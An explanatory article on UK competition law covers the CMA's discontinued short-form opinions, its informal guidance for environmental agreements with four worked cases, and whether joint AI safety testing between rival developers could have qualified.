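# UK CMA short-form opinions and informal advice on business cooperation, and their use for joint AI safety work

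## Why firms that cooperate with rivals want the regulator's view first

UK competition law forbids businesses to make agreements that restrict competition, and each business must work out for itself whether an agreement does so. The main enforcer is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) in April 2014. A firm that plans to work with a rival, for example on research or a technical standard, does not need the CMA's permission and cannot get a binding ruling in advance. It can sometimes get "comfort", which is a non-binding assurance from the enforcer that it does not expect to act against the agreement.

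As of December 2026, how much reassurance a firm can get from the CMA depends on what its agreement is about. The CMA (2014) set out a procedure for short-form opinions, which were published, non-binding views on planned agreements that raised a new legal question. It discontinued them on 15 June 2021 but left open the possibility of giving non-binding views on novel questions in some other way. Firms planning an environmental agreement can ask for informal guidance, the CMA's non-binding written view on that particular agreement. Other firms can only email the CMA. In *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the CMA invites them to do so if uncertainty about the law is putting them off a beneficial collaboration, but warns that it is unlikely to be able to act every time.

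To see why a firm would want any of this, one needs some of the law.

### What the prohibition covers

The central rule is the Chapter I prohibition, in section 2 of the Competition Act 1998. It bans agreements between businesses whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition in the UK. The Act's examples include fixing prices, sharing out markets, and limiting or controlling production, technical development or investment. The prohibition also requires a link to UK trade. If the parties carry out their agreement in the UK, or intend to, it is enough that the agreement may affect that trade. Since 1 January 2025 the prohibition has also covered agreements that firms carry out entirely abroad, if these are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. Before then, it did not cover an agreement that two companies carried out only in California.

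The Act applies to "undertakings", which the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) defines as any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed. A non-profit laboratory that sells a service can therefore be an undertaking. But a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as a single undertaking, so an arrangement between them is not an agreement between undertakings.

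"Agreement" is also a broad term. Firms can have an agreement without a contract or signature if they have expressed a shared will to cooperate. Competition law also covers decisions by trade associations and looser "concerted practices", in which firms have not reached an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation, and act on the market accordingly. Suppose two makers of domestic boilers compete for the same customers, and their engineers meet every month to swap reports of dangerous faults. Even with nothing in writing, the firms may have an agreement, or at least a concerted practice. The open question is whether it restricts competition, and the CMA says explicitly that cooperation does not do so merely because it exists.

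The two boiler makers are in a horizontal relationship because they operate in the same market and at the same level of the supply chain. An agreement between one of them and a shop that stocks its boilers would be vertical. *Collaborating with other businesses* makes clear that either kind can break the law. Joint projects between rivals are usually horizontal, and an agreement between rivals can directly remove the competition between them.

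A firm can count as a rival before it enters the market. The CMA treats it as a potential competitor if it has real, concrete possibilities of entering within a short time. Wanting to enter is not enough, though entry need not be certain. The established firm's perception can also matter, because an outsider it sees as a likely entrant may exert competitive pressure without entering.

### Restriction by object and by effect

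Some agreements are so harmful by nature that the enforcer may not need to examine their effects on the market. Lawyers call these restrictions of competition "by object". The CMA lists price fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, limits on output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay a launch. It also lists exchanges of competitively sensitive information, meaning information that could reduce uncertainty between rivals about prices, output, plans or strategy. To decide whether an agreement falls into this category, the CMA looks at its terms, its objectives, and its legal and economic context. It must interpret the category narrowly. The parties can point to benefits for competition at this stage, but only if the benefits are demonstrable, specific to the agreement and large enough to matter.

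An agreement can restrict competition by object even if that was not its only aim. The CMA may take the parties' intentions into account but does not have to prove bad ones. It cites a 2008 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, about a scheme to reduce overcapacity among beef processors in Ireland, on both output limits and mixed aims. An industry may have a respectable reason for wanting less capacity, but competitors who agree to reduce it together are still agreeing about how much to produce.

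The CMA judges all other agreements by their effects. It has to compare the market with the competition that would have existed without the agreement, and find an appreciable harm, actual or likely, to something like price, output, quality, variety or innovation. The parties' market power is a major factor. In line with a European Commission notice, the CMA generally regards an agreement between competitors as too small to matter if their combined share is no more than 10% of any market it affects, unless the agreement restricts competition by object.

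Two further rules give joint projects some help. Firms that could not have carried out a project separately, for instance because neither had the technical capability, will generally not restrict competition by doing it together. This does not apply if a less restrictive form of cooperation would have been enough. A restriction within an otherwise harmless project also falls outside the prohibition if it is proportionate and the project would be impossible without it. It does not qualify if the project would merely be harder or less profitable without it.

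If the two boiler makers only pool records of old faults, their agreement seems like one to judge by its effects, and it may have no harmful ones. If they also promise that neither will launch a new model until both have passed the same test, the purpose is still safety. But each firm has given up some of its freedom to decide when to compete, and the promise begins to resemble a limit on output. Two competent lawyers could disagree about how close the resemblance is, and the answer determines whether anyone needs to examine the agreement's effects at all.

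### How a restrictive agreement can still be lawful

An agreement that restricts competition is not yet unlawful. Section 9 of the Act exempts it if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving that benefit.
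4. It does not give the parties the chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement must meet every condition to be exempt. The second is more demanding than "fair share" suggests. The CMA defines consumers as everyone who uses the product directly or indirectly, including business customers, and the benefits that reach them must at least make up for the harm the restriction does them. Savings that the parties keep don't count towards this condition. Firms have used the exemption in practice. The CMA's *Competition law* (2026), a guide for public authorities, mentions Pool Re, an arrangement among insurers that relied on section 9 to keep terrorism cover available in Britain.

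A firm that claims the exemption must prove that it applies. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, the balance of probabilities, but the CMA, relying on a 2020 Supreme Court judgment about card fees, expects cogent empirical evidence of the claimed benefits. Such evidence is hard to produce for a new arrangement. The boiler makers would have to show, before they had any results, that their launch promise would make boilers safer and that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same. The exemption also applies only while the four conditions hold, so a firm that judged correctly on the day it signed can later be in breach because the market has changed.

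A block exemption removes much of this work. If the CMA thinks a category of agreements is likely to meet the section 9 conditions, it can recommend that the Secretary of State make an order automatically exempting every agreement that satisfies its terms. Orders for joint research and development and for specialisation agreements, under which one firm may stop making a product and buy it from the other, came into force on 1 January 2023. Another, for technology licensing agreements, came into force on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Shoosmiths (2026).

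The attraction is that the firm checks its agreement against a list of stated conditions instead of arguing about efficiencies. It must still be able to prove that it meets them all, and under the Act an order may allow the CMA to cancel the exemption for a particular agreement that turns out not to deserve it. A firm that misses a condition has to redraft its agreement or fall back on section 9. Neither route gives any protection under the competition laws of other jurisdictions, such as those of the EU. (Ministers can also take agreements outside the prohibition by an exclusion order, for exceptional reasons of public policy.)

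### What a mistake costs

A prohibited agreement is void, so neither party can enforce it, although a court may be able to remove the offending terms and keep the rest in force. The companies can also be fined. The CMA's *Competition law risk*, a short guide for businesses, gives the maximum fine as 10% of annual worldwide turnover. For a global company that does little of its business in the UK, that may be far more than the agreement was worth there.

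Customers and competitors who have suffered loss can sue for damages even if the CMA takes no action, as its chief executive pointed out in a letter to a minister (Cardell, 2026). The CMA also lists exclusion from public sector contracts as a possible consequence of breaking competition law, and this could hurt a government supplier more than a fine.

Individuals are also at risk. A court can disqualify a director from managing a company for up to 15 years, and people who take part in a cartel risk prosecution and, according to the CMA, up to five years in prison. The prison term is for a separate criminal offence and is very unlikely for engineers comparing test results. Directors who have to approve a joint project are more likely to worry about disqualification.

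### From notification to self-assessment

The Act originally let firms deal with this risk by notifying the OFT of an agreement they thought might infringe the prohibition. They could apply for guidance, which was the OFT's view of whether the agreement was likely to infringe, or for a decision. They could also request an individual exemption, which the OFT could grant for a fixed period and on conditions.

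Notification alone protected the parties, because the OFT could not fine them for anything done under the agreement between the date of notification and a date that the OFT set once it had dealt with the application. A favourable answer extended the protection. After a favourable decision, the OFT could reopen the matter only if circumstances had materially changed or if it suspected that the information behind its decision was incomplete, false or misleading. Favourable guidance gave weaker protection because the OFT could also reopen the matter after a complaint from an outsider. Even then, the OFT had to give written notice before it removed the immunity from fines, and it could backdate the removal only if it suspected that a party had supplied bad information.

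The UK's notification system ended on 1 May 2004. An EU regulation had abolished the parallel system of notifying agreements to the European Commission, and the UK changed its own Act to match. The OFT's *Modernisation* (2004) explains the replacement, a "legal exception" regime. A restrictive agreement is now lawful from the moment it meets the exemption conditions and unlawful if it fails them, whether or not an official has reviewed it. Firms have to decide for themselves, usually with lawyers, whether an agreement meets the conditions, a process called self-assessment.

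The change was sensible for most agreements. The OFT thought that businesses were generally well placed to analyse their own conduct using case law and published guidelines, and an authority that does not have to read thousands of harmless contracts can spend its time on cartels. But a firm with a new kind of project has few cases or guidelines to consult. It also carries the burden of proof and has lost the immunity that notification used to bring. If the project mostly benefits other people, as safety work often does, the easy course is to shrink it or drop it, and regulators will not hear about the collaborations that cautious legal departments turn down.

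The OFT anticipated some of this and offered two substitutes: confidential informal advice from its officials, and a published Opinion. It reserved Opinions for cases where existing precedent did not answer the question, where it saw a need for wider clarification, and where it could reply without substantial further fact-finding. (These Opinions predate the short-form opinions, which the OFT began to try out in 2010.) Neither substitute was binding. The OFT undertook only to have regard to its own Opinion if the same issue came up again, and the courts were free to disagree with it. If a firm withdrew its request, the OFT kept the information and could use it in later proceedings. A firm therefore had to consider whether asking might leave it worse off, whereas asking had made it safer under the old system.

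AI developers in Britain now have the same reasons to ask. Joint safety work, in which developers cooperate to find, measure or reduce dangers from their models, brings direct competitors together and may require them to discuss unreleased products. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development would raise a harder question if developers agreed among themselves to carry them out, because the Act lists limits on technical development among its examples of anti-competitive agreements. The regulator is also paying attention to the industry. On 24 November 2026, the day Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) published a statement that consumer protection law applies to such products. That statement dealt with how companies treat their customers, so a developer that wants to work with a rival still has to judge for itself whether their agreement is lawful.

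## The short-form opinion trial, 2010 to 2021

The published Opinions that the OFT had offered since 2004 could take years. One of them covered newspaper and magazine distribution, where each wholesaler had the exclusive right to supply the shops in its territory. The OFT released a first draft in 2005 and a second in May 2006. That month, the trade paper Press Gazette reported in *OFT stays tough on distribution agreements* (2006) that the final version was likely to appear in early 2007. It came out in October 2008.

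In that Opinion, the OFT (2008) set out factors that might bring exclusive newspaper territories within the section 9 exemption, and thought them less likely to apply to magazines, which don't have to reach shops within hours. Magazine distributors then removed exclusivity from their agreements, according to *Newspaper/magazine distributors avoid Competition Commission reference*, a note by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A non-binding Opinion could therefore change what an industry did, although these distributors were also under pressure because the OFT was deciding whether to refer the whole sector to the Competition Commission for an in-depth investigation.

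In 2010 the OFT began a trial of short-form opinions, a quicker type of opinion on planned agreements between competitors. Businesses had told the OFT that some potentially beneficial collaborations were not going ahead because the parties were afraid of breaking competition law. Under the new process, the parties agreed a statement of facts between themselves, and the OFT gave its view assuming the statement was true. Its chief executive, John Fingleton (2011), gave a target of two to three months in *A Presentation on the Importance of a Competition Agency Providing Guidance*. The OFT would take only a limited number of cases a year, so that firms would keep assessing most agreements themselves.

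### The two opinions the OFT published

The first short-form opinion came out on 27 April 2010, according to *OFT's first competition advice* (2010), a blog post published the same day. Two grocery wholesalers, Makro Self-Service and Palmer & Harvey, planned to buy jointly from suppliers they shared to get better prices. They wanted to know whether this would restrict competition.

The OFT thought it unlikely, because the two firms would not have the power to raise prices or reduce output when they sold to caterers and grocery shops, and cheaper supplies might lead them to compete harder on price. But it found that some of the information they would have to exchange could weaken competition between them. On its advice, they agreed to share only general, aggregated data, from which neither could work out anything specific or sensitive about the other.

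The opinion was 17 pages long, and the competition lawyer Patrick Harrison described it in *Two Years of OFT Short-Form Opinions* (2012) as carefully caveated. The OFT did not say in its announcement how long the opinion had taken. Other wholesalers warned in The Grocer's *P&H and Makro cosy up to create PalMak* that the decision could lead to closer scrutiny of other buying groups.

The second opinion followed on 23 August 2012. The National Farmers' Union and the Country Land and Business Association wanted to recommend to their members a standard "wayleave" rate, the fee that a landowner charges for letting a cable cross the land. Individual negotiations over these fees had been delaying rural broadband. According to The Register's *OFT makes special exemption for bumpkins' wayleave charges* (2012), the recommended rate would be below the usual commercial fees, or members might waive the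 fee in return for something like a broadband connection.

The OFT confirmed that a trade association that recommends a fixed price to its members is likely to break competition law. But it thought that the benefit of getting effective broadband to rural areas sooner could outweigh the restriction, so the recommendation "could meet" the conditions for exemption. It did not find that the conditions were met. The two associations said they were pleased, but needed to study the opinion and its legal implications before commenting further.

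This time the OFT took only 34 days from the formal request, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *Short-form opinion on rural broadband wayleave rates* (2012). Reed Smith counted the opinion as only the second since 2010, and the OFT seems not to have issued a third before it closed in 2014.

The broadband opinion is the more encouraging of the two precedents for safety work. The OFT was willing to consider the exemption seriously even though the agreement was about price, the kind enforcers treat most severely, and much of the benefit was to go to rural households that were not parties to it.

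### How the CMA's version worked

The CMA took over the process in April 2014, again as a trial, and set no end date. It also extended the process to vertical agreements. Its guidance, known by the reference number CMA27, laid down these conditions for a request:

1. The parties had a real agreement in prospect but had not yet entered into it. They also had to hold off until they had received the opinion and used it in their self-assessment.
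2. The agreement raised a new or unresolved question about the Chapter I prohibition or its EU equivalent, and an answer would help a wider audience.
3. The agreement had a material link to the UK.
4. The parties would take part in discussions before making the request, and would let the CMA publish non-confidential versions of their statement of facts and of the opinion.

To decide whether a question was new, the CMA looked at whether case law, earlier decisions or published guidance already answered it. A precedent did not necessarily rule out an opinion, since the parties could argue that it was unclear how the precedent applied to their facts. The CMA would not give an opinion on a question similar to one already pending before the EU courts or the European Commission, or on an agreement that a court or another competition authority was already dealing with. Both firms and government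 departments could request opinions.

A firm began the process with an informal email. The firm had to name the parties and the markets affected, explain the commercial reasons for the agreement and its likely effect on competition, show how it met each condition, and outline the questions it wanted answered. A firm unsure how much detail to give could ask.

The CMA then held discussions in which it tried to identify the main factual, legal and economic issues and decided whether the case deserved priority. It could turn down a case that met the conditions because it had better uses for its staff. Fingleton's speech describes how the OFT had made such choices about investigations by weighing a case's likely impact and strategic significance against the chance of success and the resources required.

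If the CMA gave the request priority, the parties drafted their joint statement of facts. The CMA could discuss with them what supporting evidence it would need, and it invited them to make a formal request only once it had enough to work with. They made the request by submitting the signed statement. They also had to supply a second version for publication, with anything confidential removed, and explain in writing why that material should stay confidential. The CMA did not accept blanket claims of confidentiality.

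A senior official then drafted the opinion and could consult other officials or members of the CMA's board. The official could also put questions to the parties, an industry regulator or another public body. If a competition problem emerged, the CMA would raise it with the parties and might suggest minor changes to remove it, much as the OFT had done with the two wholesalers' data. It would also try to include brief guidance on any other new question it noticed. Before issuing the opinion, the official consulted the CMA's Case and Policy Committee. The parties got advance notice and an embargoed copy of the press release, and the CMA put the non-confidential version of the opinion on its website.

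The CMA expected all this to take two to three months from the formal request. That estimate excluded the earlier email, discussions and drafting of the statement, which together could have taken longer. The 34 days in the broadband case also ran from the formal request, so they do not show how long the two associations had already been talking to the OFT.

The CMA did not check the parties' facts, so a short-form opinion was less useful to them to the extent that their statement was wrong or incomplete. The opinion reached no definitive conclusion on whether the agreement was lawful. Like the OFT's older Opinions, it bound neither the authority nor the courts.

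Asking also carried some risk. If an enquiry raised a new legal issue, the CMA could use it to write general guidance, or could open an investigation where it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The law restricted the CMA's disclosure of what the parties had told it, but the parties did not get the immunity from fines that notification had provided before 2004.

### Why the CMA ended it

In January 2021, the CMA's information sheet for businesses, *Environmental sustainability agreements and competition law* (2021), still recognised the CMA's discretion to issue short-form opinions, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *UK Competition* (2021). The CMA withdrew its guidance and discontinued the trial on 15 June 2021.

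It gave two reasons. During the trial, the CMA had received no application that met the criteria. It also wanted to devote its resources to its priorities after Brexit and the pandemic. So the CMA issued no short-form opinions in seven years, and the only two ever published are the OFT's.

The CMA's first reason leaves open whether any firms applied. Its notice contains no figure for applications or enquiries, so the CMA may have turned away a number of firms or heard from none. These two possibilities would point to quite different faults in the process.

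### Testing the explanations for low take-up

There is slightly more evidence about the OFT's years. Harrison, writing in March 2012 when only the grocery opinion existed, quoted Fingleton's statement from May 2011 that there had been "some approaches" since that first opinion, but that the OFT was still waiting for a suitable second application. Together with the CMA's 2021 notice, this makes it fairly safe to conclude that the criteria, or the way officials applied them, excluded some requests under the OFT. For the CMA's years, the notice shows only that the CMA accepted no requests.

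Neither statement identifies which condition caused the trouble. The OFT's restriction of opinions to agreements between competitors was probably not the main obstacle. Harrison thought the restriction odd, because distribution agreements are far more common and raised plenty of open questions. The CMA removed it in 2014 and still received no qualifying application. If it had been the main obstacle, at least one supplier or retailer should have come forward.

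Harrison's point about timing is harder to dismiss. Parties had to know what they wanted well in advance and be in no hurry to start. They also risked being told "no" about an agreement they might have defended successfully later. Reed Smith reported that some businesses and advisers found the process too slow, and responded that the broadband opinion took 34 days. That only partly answers the complaint, because so much work came before the formal request.

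Publication could also have deterred firms, because suppliers and competitors would learn about their plans. Harrison suggested this but named no firm that it had deterred, so it remains an inference. The two successful requests are consistent with it, because the applicants had little to keep secret. The farmers' groups meant to send a recommendation to all their members, and the wholesalers' suppliers would have found out about the joint purchasing as soon as it began. But this is only two cases, and they may have been the ones that raised suitable questions.

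The cost of preparation looks like a weaker explanation, at least for large companies. The CMA asked for a lot of information at the outset, including an account of the effects on competition, but a careful firm would need most of it for its self-assessment anyway. Reed Smith considered the cost of checking an agreement small compared with the possible fines. The extra expense came from agreeing a statement with the other party and talking to officials for an unknown period. That might have mattered more to small firms, but neither the OFT nor the CMA published figures on what a request cost.

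The lack of binding effect cannot have made short-form opinions worthless, since magazine distributors changed their agreements after an Opinion that was equally non-binding. It probably mattered more in combination with the other drawbacks. A firm had to accept delay, publicity and some risk of investigation in return for an opinion that bound nobody. The OFT's informal advice was not binding either, but it was confidential, so a firm that mainly wanted to know what officials thought had an obvious reason to choose it instead. Because of that confidentiality, there is no way to count how many did.

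The authorities' limited willingness to do the work may also help explain why there were so few opinions. They rationed opinions from the start. Fingleton valued guidance that narrowed legal grey areas, but he acknowledged that complete predictability about enforcement could weaken deterrence. Harrison wondered whether the team responsible was too busy. The European Commission had offered comparable "guidance letters" on novel questions from 2004 but had issued none by March 2012, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to the OFT's procedure. An offer limited to new questions that an authority considers worth its time will attract few cases, and some firms with such cases will not apply if the answer must be published.

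### The remaining promise

The CMA's offer to consider giving views "through opinions or other means" came with no criteria or timetable.

The criteria used to be in the OFT's 2004 guideline, *Modernisation* (OFT442). To judge whether a published Opinion was needed, the OFT looked in particular at how important the product was to consumers, how widely businesses were likely to adopt the new type of agreement, and how large the investment was relative to the companies. Unlike a short-form opinion, an Opinion could deal with an agreement already in operation, as the one on newspapers did.

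The CMA adopted this guideline in 2014 but has since withdrawn it. The document's web page, *Competition law modernisation*, explains that the EU regulation behind it no longer applies to the UK now that the post-Brexit transition period has ended. The page refers readers to a guide to the CMA's functions after that period (CMA, 2020), which lists the older guidance that Brexit had not affected and does not include OFT442.

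The guideline saw some use while it lasted. The clearest example is the newspaper Opinion of 2008. The two short-form opinions also count, because the OFT treated the short-form process as part of its general process for Opinions. There is no sign that the CMA published an Opinion under the guideline.

The CMA may still have the power to give Opinions even though the guideline has ended. The Competition Act requires the authority to publish general advice and information about the prohibitions, and Fingleton described the OFT's discretion over when and how to give guidance as wide. A view on one particular agreement is not general advice, but the CMA evidently believed in June 2021 that it could still give one. However, there is no longer a published procedure for obtaining an Opinion, so firms have no means of predicting whether a request would succeed.

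In July 2021, a month after the trial ended, the business secretary gave the CMA reason to think about "other means" by asking how competition law could better support the UK's climate goals. The CMA responded in *Environmental sustainability and the UK competition and consumer regimes*, and introduced its open-door policy for environmental agreements in 2023.

### Whether an AI safety agreement would have qualified

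Suppose that during the trial, a British AI developer and a rival had brought the CMA a plan. Each would test the other's unreleased models for dangerous abilities and hand over the results. Each would also promise not to release a model until the other had finished testing it.

They would have met the first condition as long as they had not begun testing each other's models, even as a pilot. They would therefore have had to wait two to three months, plus the time spent preparing the request, before starting. If they had already started, they would have been ineligible, even if they had done so because a danger seemed urgent.

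The promise to delay a release, like the one the boiler makers considered, probably raised a new question, and other developers would have wanted to know the CMA's view. The exchange of test results is less clearly new, since much law already covered information sharing between competitors. But the CMA also accepted questions about how a precedent applied to unusual facts, and the OFT's grocery opinion fits badly here. The wholesalers could solve their problem by aggregating their data, but a developer that wants to fix a dangerous model has to know which model failed and on what test.

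The link to the UK would have been the easiest condition to meet, with one party based in Britain and some of the testing done there. Two American companies working together in California would have found it harder to meet, unless they could show a substantial connection with the British market.

Consent to publication would have been the hardest condition for many developers to accept. They could have kept technical details of a dangerous ability and trade secrets about an unreleased model out of the public version, provided they explained why. But the outline of the plan would still have become public, possibly before either company was ready to announce it. A company that likes to publicise its safety work might not have minded.

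So the plan could have met all the entry conditions if the developers asked early and accepted the publicity. The CMA would still have had to give their request priority, and no one can know whether it would have done so. Even a favourable opinion would have relied on the developers' own account of the facts. The CMA could have consulted a government body with expertise in AI, but it would not have verified that the tests caught dangerous models or that a delay made anyone safer. The developers would have had to prove both if a court later considered whether their agreement qualified for the exemption.

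## The open door for environmental agreements and what it has produced

Just over two years after ending its short-form trial, the CMA resumed giving views on individual agreements, but only environmental ones. On 12 October 2023 it published its Green Agreements Guidance, which, according to the CMA's *Environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), is for businesses at the same level of the supply chain. Section 7 introduced the open-door policy, which lets firms that are still unsure about a plan after reading the guidance ask the CMA for informal guidance on it.

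Many firms should not need to ask the CMA about their environmental agreements. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a summary for businesses, lists types of agreement that are unlikely to break the law, such as joint awareness campaigns, non-binding industry targets, and projects that none of the parties could carry out individually. According to JD Supra's *Environmental sustainability agreements*, the CMA will not take enforcement action against firms that follow the guidance's principles. Firms can use the open door to ask about agreements that the published examples leave in doubt.

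### How a request works

A business or its representative, a trade association or a non-governmental organisation can apply, and should do so before the parties enter into the agreement. The agreement must have an environmental aim, such as cutting emissions or improving water quality. It can have other aims, but the CMA does not consider them.

Under the CMA's optional submission guide of April 2024, applicants should say who the parties are, which markets the agreement affects, roughly what shares of those markets the parties hold, and what would happen to the environmental problem without the agreement. They should also assess whether their plan could involve price fixing, market sharing or limits on output or innovation, and who might lose from it. If they think it could restrict competition, they can speed up the process by explaining at the outset how it meets the section 9 conditions.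 Unlike the short-form process, the guide doesn't require the agreement to raise a new question of law. Applicants only have to identify what the published guidance leaves unclear.

An applicant can talk to the CMA before submitting anything, and officials may comment on a draft. But the CMA does not guarantee that it will accept a request, and the guide sets no deadline for an answer.

If the CMA accepts, it carries out what it calls a light-touch review, using public information and whatever the applicant supplies. The review is light because the CMA does not check the applicant's claims with customers, suppliers or competitors. It can still be a lot of work for the applicant. The environmental charity WWF-UK answered two formal requests for information and a set of emailed questions, and took part in three calls. The CMA publishes its answer after the applicant has had a chance to say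 what should stay confidential.

### The terms of the assurance

The assurance has two parts. First, the CMA states that it "does not expect to take enforcement action" against the plan. This is a statement of intent, and the CMA makes clear that it is not ruling on whether the agreement is lawful. The second part is firmer, in that the CMA will not impose fines even if it later reviews the agreement and concludes that it broke the Chapter I prohibition.

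The fullest version of the conditions is in the guidance that the CMA (2024) gave to WWF-UK:

1. The applicant must not have withheld relevant information that would have made a material difference to the CMA's assessment.
2. The parties must take reasonable steps to keep the agreement under review, and reassess it if the market changes or new information comes to light.
3. If the basis for the guidance clearly no longer applies, they must reassess the agreement and, if necessary, agree changes with the CMA.
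4. If they fail to make the changes needed, the CMA can withdraw the protection from fines "from that point forward".

A footnote says that the duty to keep the agreement under review does not expose the supermarkets to fines for what they did before they received new information. An honest applicant therefore keeps its protection for past conduct, much as it would have under the old notification system. JD Supra reports that the CMA also will not seek to disqualify the companies' directors. The protection does not bind courts or people who sue for damages.

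The wording of the CMA's promise on fines varies from case to case, so a firm should check whether it is named. In the first two cases the promise covered the retailers as well as the applicant, but in the third the CMA named only the trade association that had applied. The fourth guidance contains no promise on fines. The fourth applicant may be protected anyway, because the submission guide describes this protection as a general feature of the policy wherever the CMA has no concerns or the parties have dealt with them.

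### Two agreements between supermarkets

The first request came from the Fairtrade Foundation, the charity that licenses the Fairtrade mark in the UK. It wanted supermarkets to commit publicly to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa for three to five years from a selected pool of producers. With that security, the producers could invest in greener farming. In its guidance of 21 November 2023, the CMA (2023) considered whether competing supermarkets would learn too much about each other's plans from the commitments, and whether producers outside the pool would lose business.

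The CMA thought both problems unlikely, mainly because the scheme was small and would cover less than 15% of UK banana imports, less than 10% of cocoa imports and less than 5% of coffee imports. Each supermarket would set its own shop prices and keep its actual purchase volumes to itself, and outside organisations would handle any data needed to run the scheme. The commitments on volume and duration limited the supermarkets' freedom, but the CMA thought them likely to be necessary and proportionate to the scheme's purpose. It therefore did not need to consider the section 9 exemption and did not expect to act.

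The main condition was that the CMA's assurance would lapse if the scheme expanded to cover a material part of the market, and the parties would then have to reassess the scheme. A successful pilot could therefore lose the assurance by growing, although Fairtrade can ask the CMA again.

WWF-UK's plan was larger. Leading supermarkets that together make about 60% of UK grocery sales would each require suppliers responsible for at least 80% of their supply-chain emissions to set science-based targets for reaching net zero. An existing commitment covered suppliers responsible for 50%. The supermarkets would also agree to reward suppliers that met the milestones, for example with better payment terms, and to penalise those that did not, possibly by dropping them.

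This time the CMA was concerned about costs. Some suppliers might have to spend much more than their competitors to meet a target, and a few might leave the market. If a product already had few suppliers, that could raise prices or reduce choice. The CMA could not rule this out, partly because nobody yet knew which suppliers the plan would affect, but it thought the risk of significant harm was low. Each supermarket would choose for itself which suppliers to include and how to reward or penalise them, and would want to keep enough suppliers competing for its business. Suppliers responsible for up to 20% of each supermarket's emissions could stay outside the scheme, and an industry code already restricted how supermarkets drop suppliers.

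Because some risk remained, the CMA went on to consider the exemption. WWF-UK estimated that the higher target would cut emissions by an extra 12 million tonnes a year by 2030 if every UK grocery retailer took part. The CMA reduced this to about 7 million tonnes to reflect the participants' 60% share. Using the Treasury's central value of £294 a tonne, it put the benefit in 2030 at £2.2 billion, with a range of £1.1 billion to £3.3 billion. It warned that the true figure was probably lower, since some suppliers would have cut emissions anyway and others would miss their targets. Even so, it saw credible reasons to think the plan could meet the section 9 conditions.

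The CMA did not ask suppliers for their views, although they would bear the costs. To make up for this, it required the supermarkets to take account of suppliers' feedback, and to return to the CMA if they received credible evidence that the targets were likely to significantly harm competition. It also assumed that the supermarkets would have safeguards against exchanging sensitive information about prices or strategy.

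### A trade association's recommendation

The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association with about 1,000 member companies, applied to the CMA in February 2024. It wanted to recommend that the whole industry use one company, Verisio, to assess building suppliers' environmental and social records. Suppliers would fill in one standard questionnaire instead of several, and merchants could compare them on a single platform. At the time, only 20 of the federation's 521 merchant members assessed their supply chains.

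In its guidance of 28 March 2025, the CMA (2025) worried that the recommendation would shut out Verisio's competitors. Merchants and suppliers would want to use the same provider as each other, so customers might find it hard to leave Verisio even if it raised its prices or did poorer work. After discussions with the CMA, the federation revised its proposal, promising to run a competition for the recommended role within 24 months and regularly after that, to make the questionnaire available to other providers, and to let merchants and suppliers move their data elsewhere at no extra cost. This appears to have been the first revised proposal under the policy, according to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on environmental cooperation*.

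The CMA thought these steps reduced the risk but might not be fully effective, so it considered the exemption again and tested the federation's figures. The federation had estimated that the industry would save £3.3 million or £15.5 million a year, depending on whether merchants or suppliers would otherwise have used several providers. On the CMA's most cautious assumptions, the estimates fell to £0.2 million and £1.7 million.

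It estimated that if the platform brought the industry's planned emission cuts forward by just one month, this would save 60,000 tonnes a year by 2030, with a net benefit of around £10 million in that year. It still found a small net gain in an extreme case with no direct savings, a 50% rise in the price of assessments, and much smaller climate benefits.

The CMA concluded that the proposal could meet the section 9 conditions and said it did not expect to act. This assurance depended on the federation carrying out the steps it had promised. The CMA also expected the federation to give non-members equal terms, monitor the provider's prices and quality, and shorten Verisio's initial period if 24 months proved longer than necessary. Neither federation staff nor competing merchants were to see which merchants bought from which suppliers.

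### The broker's scheme and the complaint about it

The CMA issued its fourth guidance, which appears to be the latest, to the consultancy 3Keel on 21 January 2026. In 3Keel's Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme, organisations that depend on the same land, such as food manufacturers, water companies and councils, jointly pay farmers for work like planting cover crops or restoring habitats. Over 350 farmers had received more than £21 million through pilots since 2021, and 3Keel wanted the CMA's view on the processes it had designed to expand the scheme.

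3Keel gives farmers non-binding guide prices for some of this work. The CMA (2026) thought that farmers might treat these as a target and compete less on price, especially since each would know that the others had received the same figures. In the OFT's broadband opinion, a recommended rate counted as an agreement between competitors because it came from their own associations. The CMA distinguished 3Keel's prices because they came from a broker and it had seen no sign of an understanding between the farmers to use them. Trading also took place only once a year, with a changing group of farmers, which made coordination harder. The CMA still could not rule out harm, for instance where 3Keel had a strong position in a region or farmers had little experience of pricing the work.

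The CMA also saw a conflict of interest. Some of the businesses paying for the work might also be 3Keel's consultancy clients, and 3Keel might favour them when setting guide prices or give them first choice of farmers' proposals when matching these to funders.

The CMA did not expect to act against the scheme's framework, provided 3Keel met several conditions. 3Keel should use guide prices only where a project would be impossible without them, consider giving a range instead, and never tell farmers how closely others follow the guide prices. It should also adopt a conflicts-of-interest policy, have general rules for matching farmers with funders, and keep its entry criteria fair to smaller businesses.

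The CMA assessed the framework, but not the contracts under which competing businesses would buy together and farmers would sell together, or the sensitive information they might exchange in the process. It gave practical advice on handling the information, such as using staff with no commercial role, and left the parties to assess the contracts themselves. The law firm Macfarlanes called this a missed opportunity. Its *Narrowing the lens* argued that the scheme was closer to the limits of the law than earlier ones, and that the CMA had stopped short of the endorsement the businesses needed.

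The CMA had good reasons to be careful. Whether joint buying harms competition depends on who the buyers are and their share of the market, which would differ between projects. A blanket assurance would have covered future contracts, possibly between large food companies that compete with each other. If the assurance turned out to be wrong, it would have harmed farmers and consumers whom the CMA had not consulted. 3Keel had also submitted no section 9 assessment, so the CMA had nothing to weigh against the possible harm.

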